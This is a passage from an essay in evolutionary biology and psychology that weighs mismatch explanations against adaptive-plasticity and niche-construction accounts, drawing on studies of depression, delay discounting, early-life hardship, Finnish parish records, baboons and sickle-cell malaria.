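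Some psychiatrists try to infer the past from the present. Randolph Nesse, who proposed the idea about switching projects, noted that humiliating or trapping events often set off depression, and took this as evidence of what depression was once for. Maung objects that this assumes ancestral minds worked like modern ones, which is what Nesse needed to show. The philosopher Jan Sleutels calls this mistake the "Flintstones fallacy", after the cartoon family who live like modern suburbanites in the Stone Age.

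Genetics has not helped much. Family and twin studies attribute about 37 percent of the variation in depression to genetic differences, but DNA studies put the figure at 8.9 percent and suggest that more than a hundred variants are involved, each with a weak effect. Even a variant with a strong effect on depression today might have had a quite different effect in the past. Other animals share some of the physiology of depression, such as inflammation, but Maung argues that an evolutionary explanation of inflammation would not explain depression, because inflammation also occurs in many other conditions.

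Maung concludes that the data may never favor one explanation over the others, and adds that depression might also be a byproduct, or a new product of modern life. Maung is probably right about breakdown and mismatch, since both imply that depression is harmful now and they differ only on whether it once helped. But fertility data could help to separate mismatch from persistence, which Maung denies. If people with depression left fewer surviving descendants in every society that researchers studied, it would be hard to argue that depression still raises fitness. The one national study Maung cites found that some psychiatric diagnoses were associated with having more children and others with having fewer.

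### Mismatch as an excuse

If such studies did find evidence against persistence, a defender could answer that depression was useful in the Stone Age but no longer is because of modern life. This would turn the persistence explanation into a mismatch explanation without any new evidence about the Stone Age. Researchers could rescue almost any adaptive hypothesis this way, because they can always find something new about modern life to blame. A hypothesis defended like this fails the test that Costello and colleagues set, since it could be true whether or not the predicted benefit appeared.

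Costello and colleagues defend some revisions by following the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought that scientists may reasonably protect a core theory by revising the secondary assumptions around it. In their example, psychologists in 1990 expected that spreading rumors of promiscuity would always make a rival less attractive. Later research found that the tactic works for women competing for a long-term partner, but may backfire when the men they want are looking for a brief relationship. The psychologists changed the hypothesis after its prediction failed, just as the bluebird researchers did. Lakatos judged a revision by whether it predicts something new that researchers can check. The bluebird team could have counted the spare females in each species, but they left the shortage as a guess.

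The same standard applies to mismatch claims. Horváth's team identified polarized light as the cue that drew insects to solar panels. When they changed that cue, the attraction weakened. Researchers who propose a mismatch in people should likewise specify which part of the environment has changed, and predict that the trait will do less harm, or bring its old benefit, where that part has not changed.

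The hypothesis that gay men invest more than straight men in their relatives' children illustrates how a mismatch defense can be tested. Gay men in Canada, Japan, Britain and several other industrialized countries do not report investing more, and in one study they gave less money to their siblings. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that rejection by their families might make gay men less generous. That explanation is close to a mismatch defense, and it predicts more generosity in societies that accept such men, but the evidence is divided. Samoan *fa'afafine*, who are born male, are attracted to men and usually live in a feminine role, do tend to invest somewhat more in nieces and nephews. A study of a similar group among the Urak Lawoi of Thailand found no such tendency.

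The required benefit is also very large. A niece or nephew shares half as many of a man's genes by descent as his own child would, so a man who forgoes two children would have to add at least four surviving nieces and nephews who would not otherwise have existed. Costello and colleagues know of no evidence of a benefit near that size. The hypothesis therefore makes testable predictions even with a mismatch defense added, and so far it has done badly.

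### Three criteria for a mismatch

Lea and colleagues propose three criteria for mismatch claims about disease:

- **Frequency:** the condition is more common or more severe in the novel environment than in the ancestral one.
- **Cause:** the condition depends on some environmental variable that differs between the two.
- **Mechanism:** a molecular or physiological process connects that variable to the condition.

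Comparisons between industrialized and subsistence-level populations provide evidence on the first two criteria, although subsistence-level populations are an imperfect substitute for ancestors. The best evidence for the third would be a once-favored gene variant whose effect on health has reversed. Lea and colleagues also allow for cases in which two variants once served people about equally well and one has since become harmful. They suspect this pattern is more common, because selection more often keeps a trait near some middle value than pushes it in one direction.

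Even among the handful of clear genetic cases that Lea and colleagues report, such as *APOL1*, the effects can be hard to interpret. The Samoan variant of *CREBRF* raises the risk of obesity 1.3-fold but lowers the risk of type 2 diabetes 1.6-fold, so it isn't obvious that carriers are worse off overall. Lea and colleagues say it remains unclear how widely mismatch applies to complex diseases.

The shortage of known variants is only weak evidence against mismatch, however. Most common diseases involve many genes with small effects, which are difficult to find. More basically, geneticists compare people who carry different variants. If selection long ago gave everyone the same variant, it might cause trouble today that no genetic study could detect. This matters especially for psychology. If Tooby and Cosmides were right that the genes for complex mental mechanisms are nearly universal, the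 most convincing genetic test is unavailable for the mechanisms they care about, and researchers have to rely on physiology and behavior.

### Gut parasites and depression

The criteria are easiest to understand when applied to a relatively strong claim and a weak one. People carried parasitic worms in their guts for most of human history, and modern sanitation and medicine have removed them from most people in rich countries. According to the "old friends" hypothesis, the immune system evolved to work in the presence of such parasites and various microbes, and without them it is more likely to overreact, causing inflammatory disease or attacking the body's own tissues.

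Lea and colleagues consider the evidence on the frequency and cause of inflammatory and autoimmune disorders relatively clear. These disorders became more common during the twentieth century, too quickly for genetic change to be a likely explanation, and researchers have linked the rise to reduced exposure to parasites and microorganisms. The cause is less certain than the rise itself, because diets, medicines and diagnosis changed over the same decades, and the hypothesis covers microbes as well as worms. To isolate the effect of worms, researchers would have to compare infected and uninfected people who are otherwise similar, or follow people's health after adding or removing the infection.

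The proposed mechanism is reasonable. A worm that calms its host's immune system survives longer, so hosts may have evolved stronger immune responses to compensate, and these would be excessive once the worms are gone. Signs of past selection on variants linked to autoimmune disease give some genetic support, but they do not show that any one variant protected people against worms, or that its effect on health reversed when the worms disappeared. The evidence is good for frequency and fair for cause, but the account of the mechanism is incomplete.

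The mismatch explanation of depression has difficulty meeting the first criterion. Maung cites evidence that depression is more common in urban areas marked by deprivation and social fragmentation, and that mental disorders have increased among young people in recent decades. These findings suggest that modern conditions matter, but they compare novel environments with each other. The relevant comparison is with people who live more like ancestral foragers. That comparison is hard to make because emotional life varies so much between cultures that the same questionnaire may not measure the same condition in each.

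The cause is even less clear. If low mood evolved to prevent fights with dominant members of small groups, researchers should look at how rank and conflict have changed. If it evolved to stop people from switching projects too soon, they should look at careers and marriages, which Nesse thinks are now so large and hard to replace that low mood no longer helps. The evidence about deprived neighborhoods does not favor either version, because living in one could make people depressed even if low mood had never been useful. Without an agreed cause, researchers cannot say exactly what a mechanism should explain.

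Nesse's version could still be made more precise. It might predict, for example, that after a serious setback, people with only one possible career stay depressed longer than people with several. A study that found no such difference would be evidence against the explanation. A psychiatrist who did find the difference would have learned something useful about depression, but would still have to show that depression once helped foragers.

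## The view that modern behavior is adaptive plasticity

People who explain a harmful behavior by mismatch assume that an evolved rule is producing bad results in an environment it didn't evolve for. Human behavioral ecologists, who began work in the 1970s, instead expect behavior to suit its environment, and they model it as a flexible, fitness-raising response to local conditions. When people in a poor neighborhood have children young or spend their wages quickly, a behavioral ecologist first asks whether any other behavior would work better there.

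### Rules that depend on conditions

A plastic trait follows a rule of the form "in conditions A do X, in conditions B do Y". Kometani and Ohtsubo (2022), in *Can impulsivity evolve in response to childhood environmental harshness?*, give the example of an acorn barnacle that normally grows a cone-shaped shell. Where a predatory snail lives nearby, some of the barnacles grow a bent shell, which protects them better but leaves them less fertile. If *f* again stands for fitness, such a rule pays only when

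*f*(X, A) > *f*(Y, A) and *f*(Y, B) > *f*(X, B).

Bending is adaptive plasticity only if bent shells do better among snails and worse elsewhere. If they did better everywhere, selection would favor bent shells in all barnacles, and if they did worse even among snails, bending would be damage rather than defense.

Behavioral ecologists apply the same reasoning to human decisions. In *Niche Construction, Human Behavior, and the Adaptive-Lag Hypothesis*, Laland and Brown describe Monique Borgerhoff Mulder's study of marriage among the Kipsigis of Kenya, where some men have several wives. Biologists already had a model of when a female animal does better by sharing a male. Suppose a bachelor owns 10 acres and a man with one wife owns 30. A bride would get 10 acres from the bachelor or 15 from the married man, so if land limits how many children a woman can raise, she should prefer the married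 man. The model was good at predicting when Kipsigis women would marry a man who already had a wife.

According to Laland and Brown, behavioral ecologists think that humans evolved as generalists in variable environments, and that selection favored a broad ability to choose whatever strategy raises fitness in the current conditions. This view does not require the Kipsigis to have a special instinct about acreage.

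### Symons's objection

The anthropologist Donald Symons thought that this kind of research missed the point of evolutionary explanation. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990), he distinguished whether a behavior is adaptive, meaning that it raises fitness now, from whether it is an adaptation. The taste for sugar is probably an adaptation that is no longer adaptive. Conversely, Laland and Brown call dairy farming an adaptive cultural practice but not an adaptation, since there are no genes for keeping cows.

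Symons complained that behavioral ecologists studied outcomes without proposing or testing any hypothesis about the mental mechanisms that selection had built. In the Kipsigis study, for example, counts of children cannot show whether women choose well because they have an evolved mechanism for judging husbands or because they are intelligent and their relatives give good advice.

Symons was right that a useful behavior is not proof of an evolved rule for producing it. But his objection matters less in a dispute about mismatch, because mismatch claims are about outcomes. To show that modern life has lowered the fitness value of a trait, researchers need the data on births and survival that behavioral ecologists collect. Most of those data come from small preindustrial communities, which is a bigger problem for behavioral ecologists than Symons's objection. Laland and Brown acknowledge that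 every animal's flexibility has limits, so success among the Kipsigis is only modest evidence about office workers.

### When plasticity pays

Flexibility sounds as if it should always be an advantage, but a simple calculation shows why it often isn't. Suppose that conditions are safe 60 percent of the time and harsh 40 percent. An individual whose traits suit the conditions has a fitness of 1, and an individual whose traits don't has a fitness of 0.5. A type that always develops for safe conditions averages

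0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

A plastic type develops according to a cue. Let *r* be the reliability of the cue, meaning the probability that it leads to the right trait, and let the machinery for detecting and responding to it cost 0.05. The plastic type averages

*r* × 1 + (1 − *r*) × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 + 0.5*r*.

This is more than 0.8 only if *r* is greater than 0.7. An individual that relied on a cue that is right two times in three would average 0.78, less than one that ignored it. The fixed type is right 60 percent of the time without a cue, and the cost of plasticity adds another ten percentage points to the accuracy the cue needs. If conditions were safe 90 percent of the time, even a perfect cue would only let the plastic type match the fixed one.

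These averages assume that members of the same generation meet different conditions. If harsh times affect a whole generation at once, a less reliable cue is enough to favor plasticity, because growth multiplies across generations and one bad generation makes all later ones smaller. The fixed type's long-run growth factor is then 1^0.6 × 0.5^0.4, or about 0.76, and the cue's reliability needs to be only about 0.62.

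A trait that sets in childhood poses a further difficulty, because the child must read present conditions correctly and those conditions must last. Suppose a child reads them correctly 90 percent of the time, and conditions change before adulthood in a quarter of lives, as often for the better as for the worse. The trait then suits adult life with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7, where the second product counts wrong readings that happen to match the changed conditions. Even 90 percent accuracy in childhood is therefore only enough to break even.

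More elaborate models give the same result. Frankenhuis, Nettle and Dall (2019) write in *A case for environmental statistics of early-life effects* that committing early is beneficial when conditions differ between generations but stay stable within a lifetime, when cues are reliable, and when remaining flexible has a drawback. Without that drawback, an animal would do better to keep learning all its life. Researchers seldom check whether real environments meet these requirements. Frankenhuis and colleagues cite a review of 58 experiments on how parents' surroundings affect offspring, only 7 of which gave or cited data on whether conditions in the wild are correlated across generations.

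### Early births where lives are short

The best-known adaptive reinterpretation concerns teenage motherhood. In the early 1990s the public health researcher Arline Geronimus proposed that hardship wears down the health of Black women in poor American neighborhoods unusually early, a process Geronimus called weathering. In data on first births to Black women in low-income areas of Michigan, the odds of a low-weight baby were roughly three times as high at age 34 as at 15, so waiting seemed to make a healthy birth less likely.

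Help from grandmothers strengthens the argument. Suppose women in some neighborhood can expect to stay healthy until 55. If mothers and daughters both give birth at 20, a grandmother is 40 when her grandchild is born and has 15 healthy years to help. If both wait until 30, she is 60 and may need care herself.

In 2010 Daniel Nettle examined the same idea in England with data on 8,660 families. In deprived neighborhoods, where people can expect fewer years of healthy life, mothers had their first child younger, had lighter babies and breastfed for a shorter time. Nettle called this a comprehensible response to poverty, though one with disadvantages for the children, who did worse on a verbal test at age five.

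The English pattern is what a behavioral ecologist would predict, but people who expect little from school or a career also have less reason to delay children, whatever their life expectancy. To show that early births raise fitness, researchers would have to compare early and late mothers in the same poor neighborhood and count their surviving descendants. Geronimus's birth-weight data come closer to that test than Nettle's comparison between neighborhoods, though the women who gave birth at 34 may have differed in other ways from those who gave birth at 15.

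### Taking the smaller reward now

Delay discounting is the preference for a smaller reward now over a larger one later. This preference makes sense when the later reward may never come. A promise of $100 in five years is worth only $59 on average if there is a 10 percent chance each year of losing it.

Gillian Pepper and Daniel Nettle argued in 2017 that uncertainty of this kind could explain why poorer people on average save less, smoke more and have children earlier. As Kometani and Ohtsubo summarize the argument, someone who does not expect to survive until next year has little reason to save for the distant future. Pepper and Nettle regarded such behavior as appropriate to its context and possibly an evolved response.

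An experiment by Celeste Kidd and colleagues in 2013 shows how quickly people adjust to unreliability. An adult promised each of 28 young children better art supplies, then either brought them or returned without them and apologized. The adult then offered the child one marshmallow now or two after a wait of up to 15 minutes. Children whose adult had kept the promise waited about 12 minutes on average, and 9 of 14 waited the full time. Children whose adult had broken it waited about 3 minutes on average, and only 1 of 14 waited the full time. The sample is small, but the difference is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

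These children reacted sensibly to one adult, within minutes. The result does not show that a poor childhood makes people impatient for life, or that impatience leads to more descendants. A response is reasonable if it serves a person's goals given what the person knows, but it raises fitness only if it leads to more descendants. For example, a tenant who takes money today to avoid eviction acts reasonably, whether or not the decision affects how many grandchildren the tenant has. Adaptive reinterpretations often give good evidence that a behavior is reasonable and then assume that it raises fitness.

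The distinction also matters for deciding which risk is responsible. Kometani and Ohtsubo asked people to choose between, for example, 4,100 yen tomorrow and 5,100 yen after 33 days. For someone who cares only about the average payoff, the smaller sum is better only if there is more than about a 20 percent chance that the larger one will not arrive. The chance that a Japanese adult in early middle age will die within a month is far below 1 percent. A short life expectancy therefore could not justify taking the smaller sum, although distrust or an urgent bill could.

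Kometani and Ohtsubo then tested whether impulsiveness benefits people who grew up poor. They surveyed 692 Japanese adults, nearly all aged 40 to 45, and measured impulsiveness by delay discounting, willingness to gamble and a questionnaire about planning and relationships. Their indicators of fitness were number of children, whether the person had ever married, household income, perceived social status and satisfaction with life. If impulsiveness were an adaptive response to poverty, it should go with higher scores on these indicators among people from poor homes and lower scores among people from richer ones.

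None of the results showed this pattern. People who scored as impulsive on the questionnaire did worse on all five indicators, whatever their childhood had been like. Those who discounted the future steeply did no better or worse. Willingness to gamble was associated with having more children only among people from richer homes, the opposite of the prediction. A poor childhood did not even predict steeper discounting or greater willingness to gamble.

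This is the most direct test of the idea in people, but it isn't decisive. Income and life satisfaction are weak substitutes for number of descendants. The researchers also excluded 3,446 of their 4,579 recruits for failing attention checks, and people who fail such checks may well be the most impulsive.

### Do "fast" traits belong together?

Many psychologists explain early births and impatience with what they call life-history theory, a name borrowed from biology. In their version, a harsh childhood pushes people toward a "fast" life of early reproduction and risk-taking, while a secure childhood pushes them toward a "slow" life of planning and long investment in a few children. Nettle and Frankenhuis (2020) argue in *Life-history theory in psychology and evolutionary biology* that the shared name is misleading. Biologists use the theory mainly to explain how populations or species in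 different environments evolve different patterns of growth and reproduction. It does not require individuals to adjust to their own childhoods. The fast–slow scale appeared in all 20 psychology papers that Nettle and Frankenhuis sampled, but in only 2 of 20 papers on other species. The biological theory's success in explaining why mice breed sooner than elephants therefore gives little support to the psychological claim.

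Zietsch and Sidari (2019), in *A critique of life history approaches to human trait covariation*, go further and reject life-history theory as a model of why certain traits occur together in the same person. One alternative explanation is genetic. Parents who have children early and plan little may pass on genes that contribute to both habits and also raise their children in a poor home. The children would then seem to have adjusted to hardship when they had partly inherited their parents' dispositions. *Genetic and Phenotypic Associations of the Polygenic Score of Delay Discounting* (2026) gives this explanation some support. It found that a polygenic score for delay discounting, which adds up the small effects of many gene variants, was associated with both education and the timing of births. The paper presents this result as consistent with a fast–slow pattern, but the result also means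 that a correlation between a hard childhood and early births is not enough to establish plasticity.

The scheme still has defenders. Del Giudice (2020) accepts that critics have found gaps in the theory and that some genetic findings contradict common assumptions about early experience, but answers Zietsch and Sidari point by point. Woodley of Menie, Luoto and colleagues also dispute the critique, partly by reanalyzing genetic data. Sear (2020), in *Do human 'life history strategies' exist?*, is more selective, seeing promise in the ideas that reproduction trades off against health and that environments shape individual lives. Neither idea depends on a single fast–slow scale. Kometani and Ohtsubo cite Sear's review when noting the lack of evidence that the supposed fast traits cluster together.

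### A gene variant in nomads and settlers

Another much-cited case concerns *DRD4*, a gene for one of the brain's receptors for dopamine, a chemical involved in attention and reward. Some studies have linked one version, called 7R, to novelty seeking and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. In 2008 Dan Eisenberg and colleagues compared about 150 Ariaal men in northern Kenya, some nomadic herders and others recently settled. Men with 7R were better nourished than men without it among the nomads, but worse nourished among the settled men. One interpretation, much like Yong and Kanazawa's idea about nomadic foragers, is that restlessness helps a man who has to find pasture and guard animals.

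This result is a genotype-by-environment interaction, since the men carried different genetic variants. It isn't plasticity like the barnacle's, because no man changed his trait to suit his surroundings. Writers often cite it as a case of a "disorder" that is really adaptive, but mismatch theorists could cite it just as easily, because the same variant seems to help in an older way of life and harm in a newer one.

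The evidence for either interpretation is also weak. The team measured body composition rather than number of surviving children, and did so only once in a small sample. Studies of single candidate genes for behavior have often failed to replicate. Hoogland and Ploeger list 7R among several "plasticity" variants that may make carriers more sensitive to their surroundings, for better or worse, but they describe the evidence for any one variant as mixed.

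### Does early hardship prepare people for later hardship?

The strongest tests of adaptive plasticity concern developmental mismatch. This idea rests on the predictive adaptive response hypothesis, which holds that early life prepares the body for similar adult conditions. The main rival is the developmental constraint hypothesis, also called the silver spoon hypothesis, which holds that a good start helps people in any adult environment and a bad start harms them in any. The first hypothesis predicts that people who grew up poor cope better with adult hardship than people who grew up comfortably, while the second predicts that they cope worse. Data from the Dutch famine could not show which is right, because nearly everyone exposed to it in the womb had plenty to eat later in life.

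Hayward and Lummaa (2013), in *Testing the evolutionary basis of the predictive adaptive response hypothesis*, therefore studied people who lived in four Finnish farming parishes between 1751 and 1877, before modern medicine and birth control. About 42 percent died before the age of 15, and conditions varied from year to year. Hayward and Lummaa used church records to follow 4,251 children, 1,028 women and 1,008 men. They judged how good each year was by infant deaths and by spring temperature, which affected the rye harvest. For one parish, they also used crop yields.

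People did not benefit when conditions later in life matched those around their birth. In cold springs, children born around other cold springs died more often than children born around warm ones, the opposite of what would be expected if early conditions prepared them for similar ones later. In the parish with crop records, mortality was highest among children who experienced poor harvests both around birth and later. Adults born in hard times also showed no advantage when hard times returned.

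This is good evidence against forecasts that reach decades ahead, which the theory gives the least reason to expect. It is weaker evidence against short-range forecasts, because the data could not show whether conditions before birth prepare a baby for its first year, when selection is strongest. Women's yearly chance of giving birth did not vary with the conditions measured, so the study provides little evidence on whether matching improves fertility. Hayward and Lummaa also cite a study of historical Quebec in which people lived longer if they stayed in the kind of habitat that suited their season of birth. It covered only survival past 60, which matters less for fitness.

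Experiments on animals can properly separate the effects of early and adult conditions. Lea, Tung and colleagues (2018) report in *Developmental plasticity* that researchers have compared all four combinations of good and bad early and adult conditions in dozens of short-lived species. The results favor constraint more often than forecasting. Red squirrels and zebra finches are exceptions, because both responded to sounds that signaled the conditions ahead. This evidence is less favorable to forecasting than the account by Hoogland and Ploeger, who drew mainly on stress experiments in rodents.

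Baboons, as long-lived primates, are a closer comparison for people. Rosenbaum, Malani and colleagues (2025), in *Testing early life effects frameworks*, used records from 1974 to 2023 on 295 wild female baboons in Kenya. They asked whether a female was more likely to conceive, give birth or raise an infant to weaning when rainfall or her social rank resembled what she had experienced early in life. They compared each female with herself in different years, which controls for fixed differences between animals.

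Neither low rainfall early in life nor a difference between early and adult rainfall affected any of the three outcomes. Females whose rank had changed greatly lost more infants, but the result was weak (*p* = 0.081) and became weaker after correction for the number of tests. Ranks also tend to change when groups split up or animals fall ill, and either event could harm infants directly. The study gave little support to constraint either. Rosenbaum and colleagues suspect that early hardship harms females mainly by shortening their lives, since lifespan accounts for 80 to 90 percent of the differences in their lifetime reproductive success.

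The best recent evidence for forecasting in people comes from India. In *Prenatal and postnatal droughts interact in shaping cognitive development*, Pradella, Gabrysch and van Ewijk (2026) matched rainfall records to the reading and arithmetic scores of about two million rural children aged 11 to 16. They compared children from the same district, where the timing of droughts is close to random. Among children not exposed to drought before birth, a drought in the second year of life lowered the chance of a perfect total score by 1.44 percentage points. Among those who were exposed before birth, the effect of a second-year drought was 2.80 points higher, which more than offset the loss. The pattern also appeared for droughts in the third year, but not the first, perhaps because breastfeeding protected infants.

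Preparation before birth could produce this result, and the gap of two or three years is short enough for a forecast to be useful. Selective survival could also produce it. If prenatal drought killed the frailest children, the survivors would be hardier on average and would seem well prepared for the next drought. Rosenbaum and colleagues describe a similar effect in roe deer. Prenatal drought on its own slightly lowered test scores. Pradella and colleagues measured schoolwork rather than survival or reproduction, so their result supports a protective response but doesn't show that it raises fitness.

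### The same burden of proof

An adaptive explanation of modern behavior needs as much evidence as a mismatch explanation. Its defenders have to identify a cue, show that it was reliable enough to make responding to it worthwhile, and show that people change in response to it. They also have to show that the response leads to higher fitness than the alternative in one set of conditions and lower fitness in the other. Kidd's team demonstrated a response to a cue and Nettle found an association with local conditions, but neither compared the fitness of people who responded differently to the same conditions. The Finnish and Japanese researchers attempted that comparison and did not find the predicted benefit.

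A defender can answer that the benefit has disappeared because people now use contraception. Kometani and Ohtsubo allowed for this by counting marriage and income, which would have led to more children in ancestral environments. But this argument turns the explanation into one based on mismatch, as it does for depression, and the defender then needs evidence about the past. The same issue arises with small families in rich countries and with the insurance hypothesis, which holds that people store fat because their food supply is insecure.

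Even a proven case of plasticity would not refute a mismatch claim, because a plasticity claim compares two responses in one environment, while a mismatch claim compares one trait in two environments. Both could be true in the pattern that Kometani and Ohtsubo looked for, in which impulsive people from poor homes do better than patient people from poor homes but worse than anyone from a richer home. Impulsivity would then be the better response to poverty, but modern poverty might still be worse for these people than the conditions in which the response evolved. To rule that out, a behavioral ecologist would have to compare modern poverty with the ancestral environment, and would need the same evidence about the past that critics say mismatch theorists lack.

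## The view that people build environments that suit them

Laland and Brown think that modern life differs less from the ancestral environment than it seems, because people made most of their modern surroundings to suit human bodies. Many evolutionary psychologists infer from the speed of technological change that humans lag unusually far behind their environment. Laland and Brown accept that every species lags to some extent, but they reject the claim that the human lag is unusually large. Laland, Kendal and Brown (2007) went further in *The Niche Construction Perspective*, recommending that researchers reject this "adaptive-lag hypothesis" altogether.

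### Changing the environment instead of the trait

Niche construction theory holds that organisms fit their surroundings both because selection adapts them to their environments and because they change those environments to suit themselves. For example, termites build mounds whose thick outer walls, full of fine tunnels, keep the larvae at a nearly steady temperature whatever the weather.

Counteractive niche construction offsets a change in conditions. When the weather turns cold, people put on clothes and light fires, so their skin cools much less than the air does, and selection for cold-resistant bodies is weak. Inceptive niche construction creates new conditions. When people began living in large permanent settlements, they exposed themselves to measles, smallpox and typhoid, which thrive in dense populations with poor sanitation.

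This argument differs from the behavioral ecologists' claim that people are flexible. Suppose an animal does well with trait X in condition A, and the condition then changes to B. A flexible animal switches to trait Y, while a niche-constructing animal changes B back into A and keeps X. Earthworms are an extreme case of niche construction. Their ancestors lived in water, and after a very long time on land their bodies still work much like those of aquatic animals. They can live this way because their tunneling and casting change the soil so that they can draw in large amounts of water.

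The two claims also need different evidence. Researchers test flexibility by checking whether people behave differently in different conditions. To test counteractive niche construction, they would have to measure the conditions people experience, such as the temperature inside a shelter, and compare them with ancestral ones.

### Three reasons to expect a small lag

Laland and Brown's first reason is that people design things around their bodies. A cup suits an animal with a dexterous hand that reaches its mouth, but is useless to most others. People settled on the shape of a cup by giving up designs they found less useful, not because a gene specifies it. A refrigerator does the same job as an ancestral food store. A city can therefore make many of the same demands on the body as a savanna, even if it looks nothing like one.

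This reasoning works best for conditions that people can feel. A cold person looks for warmth, but people can't feel that they lack gut worms, and someone who takes an elevator feels only relief. People build to satisfy evolved preferences, which are proxy rewards, so a building can please its users while removing the exercise that protects their arteries. *Evolutionary Mismatch in Mating* similarly argues that evolved psychology produced social media, large anonymous societies and reliable birth control, which now act on that same psychology.

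The second reason is that people use culture to solve problems that earlier culture caused. Disease spread in cities, and their inhabitants eventually built drains, sewers and water treatment plants. Other species can also solve problems of their own making, but usually by genetic evolution. Spiders on webs are exposed to birds, and some now build dummy spiders from silk and prey remains, a habit that took many generations of predation to evolve. People can invent a remedy and teach it to others within one lifetime.

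But the argument sets no limit on how long a repair may take. The first cities are more than 5,000 years old, and most city dwellers had no effective sewers or clean water until the nineteenth century or later. Repairs can also leave the underlying mismatch in place. Laland and Brown note that some children carry genes that did little harm in ancestral environments but make them nearsighted when they do close work such as reading. Glasses correct their sight, so selection barely acts against those genes, and people who carry them still need glasses.

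The third reason is that populations evolve genetically when cultural change doesn't solve a problem. Laland and Brown's main example is a group of Kwa-speaking farmers in West Africa who cleared forest to grow yams. Water collected in the clearings, mosquitoes bred in it, and malaria became more common. A variant of the hemoglobin gene that protects against malaria then spread among these farmers, but less so among Kwa speakers who farmed differently.

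Laland and Brown say that this change restored adaptiveness, but it also caused serious harm. One copy of the variant protects its carrier against malaria, while two copies cause sickle cell disease. If the variant makes up 10 percent of the copies of the gene in a population, about 18 percent of people have one copy and 1 percent have two. The variant also spread because people without it died younger or had fewer children. Whether such genetic responses are usually quick enough to matter has to be judged from measured rates of human evolution.

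### What population growth shows

Laland and Brown cite population growth since farming began as evidence that human niche construction usually works. They think it would be puzzling if people had started to thrive just as they left the environment that shaped them. If about 5 million people were alive when farming began and 8 billion are alive now, the population has grown 1,600-fold in about 400 generations, or just under 2 percent per generation on average. This growth came with farming, technology and medicine, which are among the greatest differences between modern and ancestral life.

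This is strong evidence that modern conditions have not been bad for human reproduction overall. But it concerns absolute fitness, which here means the number of surviving offspring that people leave. Selection on a trait depends on relative fitness, meaning how many offspring its carriers leave compared with people who lack it. A population can grow quickly even if one of its common traits is slowing that growth. Suppose that women left the following numbers of surviving children (the figures are invented):

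| | Ancestral environment | Modern environment |
|---|---|---|
| Strong taste for sugar | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| Weak taste for sugar | 2.0 | 5.0 |

Suppose a strong taste for sugar used to raise the average number of children from 2.0 to 2.2, but in the modern environment lowers it from 5.0 to 4.5. Everyone now has more children, and the population more than doubles each generation. That growth can show that people with the strong taste have more children than they used to, but not that they have fewer than people without it, especially if nearly everyone has the strong taste.

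Laland and Brown anticipate part of this objection, replying that population growth rates provide an estimate of relative fitness and that modern practices clearly lead to faster growth than Pleistocene foraging did. However, this compares two whole ways of life, each combining many traits and customs. The comparison makes it unlikely that most human traits have become seriously harmful to reproduction, which is close to what Laland and Brown claim, but it cannot show that any particular trait is harmless.

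The table also shows how the two sides can reach different conclusions by measuring mismatch differently. Women with a strong taste for sugar are not mismatched if the measure is total fitness, because they have more surviving children than their ancestors did, but they are mismatched if the measure is what the taste itself contributes to fitness. Population growth is also a poor guide to harms that affect health but not fitness. Laland and Brown treat the roughly stable populations of rich countries as further evidence of largely adaptive behavior, but falling birth rates have made that interpretation harder to defend.

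### Do organisms build in their own favor?

Laland later debated the theory with skeptics in a jointly written paper, *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014). Both sides agreed that organisms change their surroundings and that these changes affect evolution. They disagreed about whether niche construction is an evolutionary process in its own right. The skeptics reserve that term for processes that change gene frequencies directly, such as natural selection and mutation, and they class niche construction, like climate change, as something that can cause selection. This dispute is mostly about definitions, and mismatch explanations do not depend on how it is resolved.

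A second, more important disagreement is whether organisms systematically improve their own environments. Natural selection removes variants that lower fitness, but the skeptics see no similar process that removes harmful niche construction. For instance, parasites competing inside a host may take so much from it that it dies sooner. Laland replied that organisms build by using genetic or learned information, and that selection or learning would eliminate information that lowered fitness on average. He claimed that building usually helps the builder in the short term, but acknowledged that its effects can accumulate over generations and become harmful.

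The reply makes Laland's claim more plausible but less useful as an argument against mismatch. If selection is the filter, it works as slowly here as anywhere else, so it has not yet had time to filter recent inventions. Learning is faster, but people learn only from effects they notice. Scott-Phillips and colleagues agreed that data could in principle settle the matter, but disagreed about how easily.

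The breadth of the concept makes it harder to test whether niche construction is helpful on average. The standard definition includes even the layer of warm, moist air around a mammal's body and the chemical changes in the soil beneath a corpse. Critics in archaeology add that some writers now apply the term to nearly all learned behavior, so that "cultural niche construction" means little more than "culture".

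Bourrat and Griffiths argue that niche construction complicates the idea of adaptation to an environment without removing it. Let *G* stand for the genetic makeup of a population and *E* for its environment. Niche construction theory describes them with two linked equations:

d*G*/d*t* = *F*(*G*, *E*) and d*E*/d*t* = *H*(*G*, *E*).

In the first equation, the rate of genetic change depends on the population's current genes and environment. In the second, the rate of environmental change depends on them too, whereas in the traditional picture the environment changes independently of the genes. In both cases, the environment can change faster than the genes can follow, and fitness can fall as a result, even if the population caused the change. Bourrat and Griffiths therefore consider the theory "perfectly compatible" with mismatch, and they read Laland and Brown as proposing an empirical hypothesis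 about how large the human lag is.

There is little evidence on that hypothesis. Laland and Brown suspect that humans lag behind their environments less than other primates do. Lea and colleagues suggest that mismatches may be unusually frequent in humans, because culture can transform an environment within a few generations. Neither side has measured the lag in a range of species. A comparison with other primates might also make the human lag look small, because people have cleared many of the forests in which those primates evolved.

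### When the builder and the user have different interests

Laland and Brown expect niche construction to bring immediate fitness benefits to builders and also "to those who purchase constructed resources." In their timber example, logging companies get rich and their customers enjoy wooden homes and furniture, while the golden lion tamarins that live in the forest decline.

It is reasonable to say that buyers help shape simple tools. A person who buys a leaky cup notices the leak on the first day, and the maker loses a customer. Competition between makers therefore pushes the design toward what suits the user.

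The same competition can have a different result when the pleasure is immediate and the harm is slow. People notice a snack's taste at the first bite, but its contribution to heart disease takes decades and is hard to separate from that of everything else they eat. A company that adjusts the sugar and salt until sales peak will suit its customers' tastes but may do nothing for their health, even if it intends no harm. Solar panels are a more extreme case, because people designed them for their own purposes and the mayflies that lay eggs on them had no influence on the design. Shoppers do influence how snacks are made, but mainly through the effects they notice before deciding whether to buy again.

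The skeptics in the 2014 debate argued that what an organism builds affects many other organisms, and that Laland's reasons for expecting a benefit apply only to the builder. Laland and Brown's argument is therefore strongest for a household that makes its own clothes and shelter, and weaker for a modern economy, in which people buy nearly everything they use from strangers.

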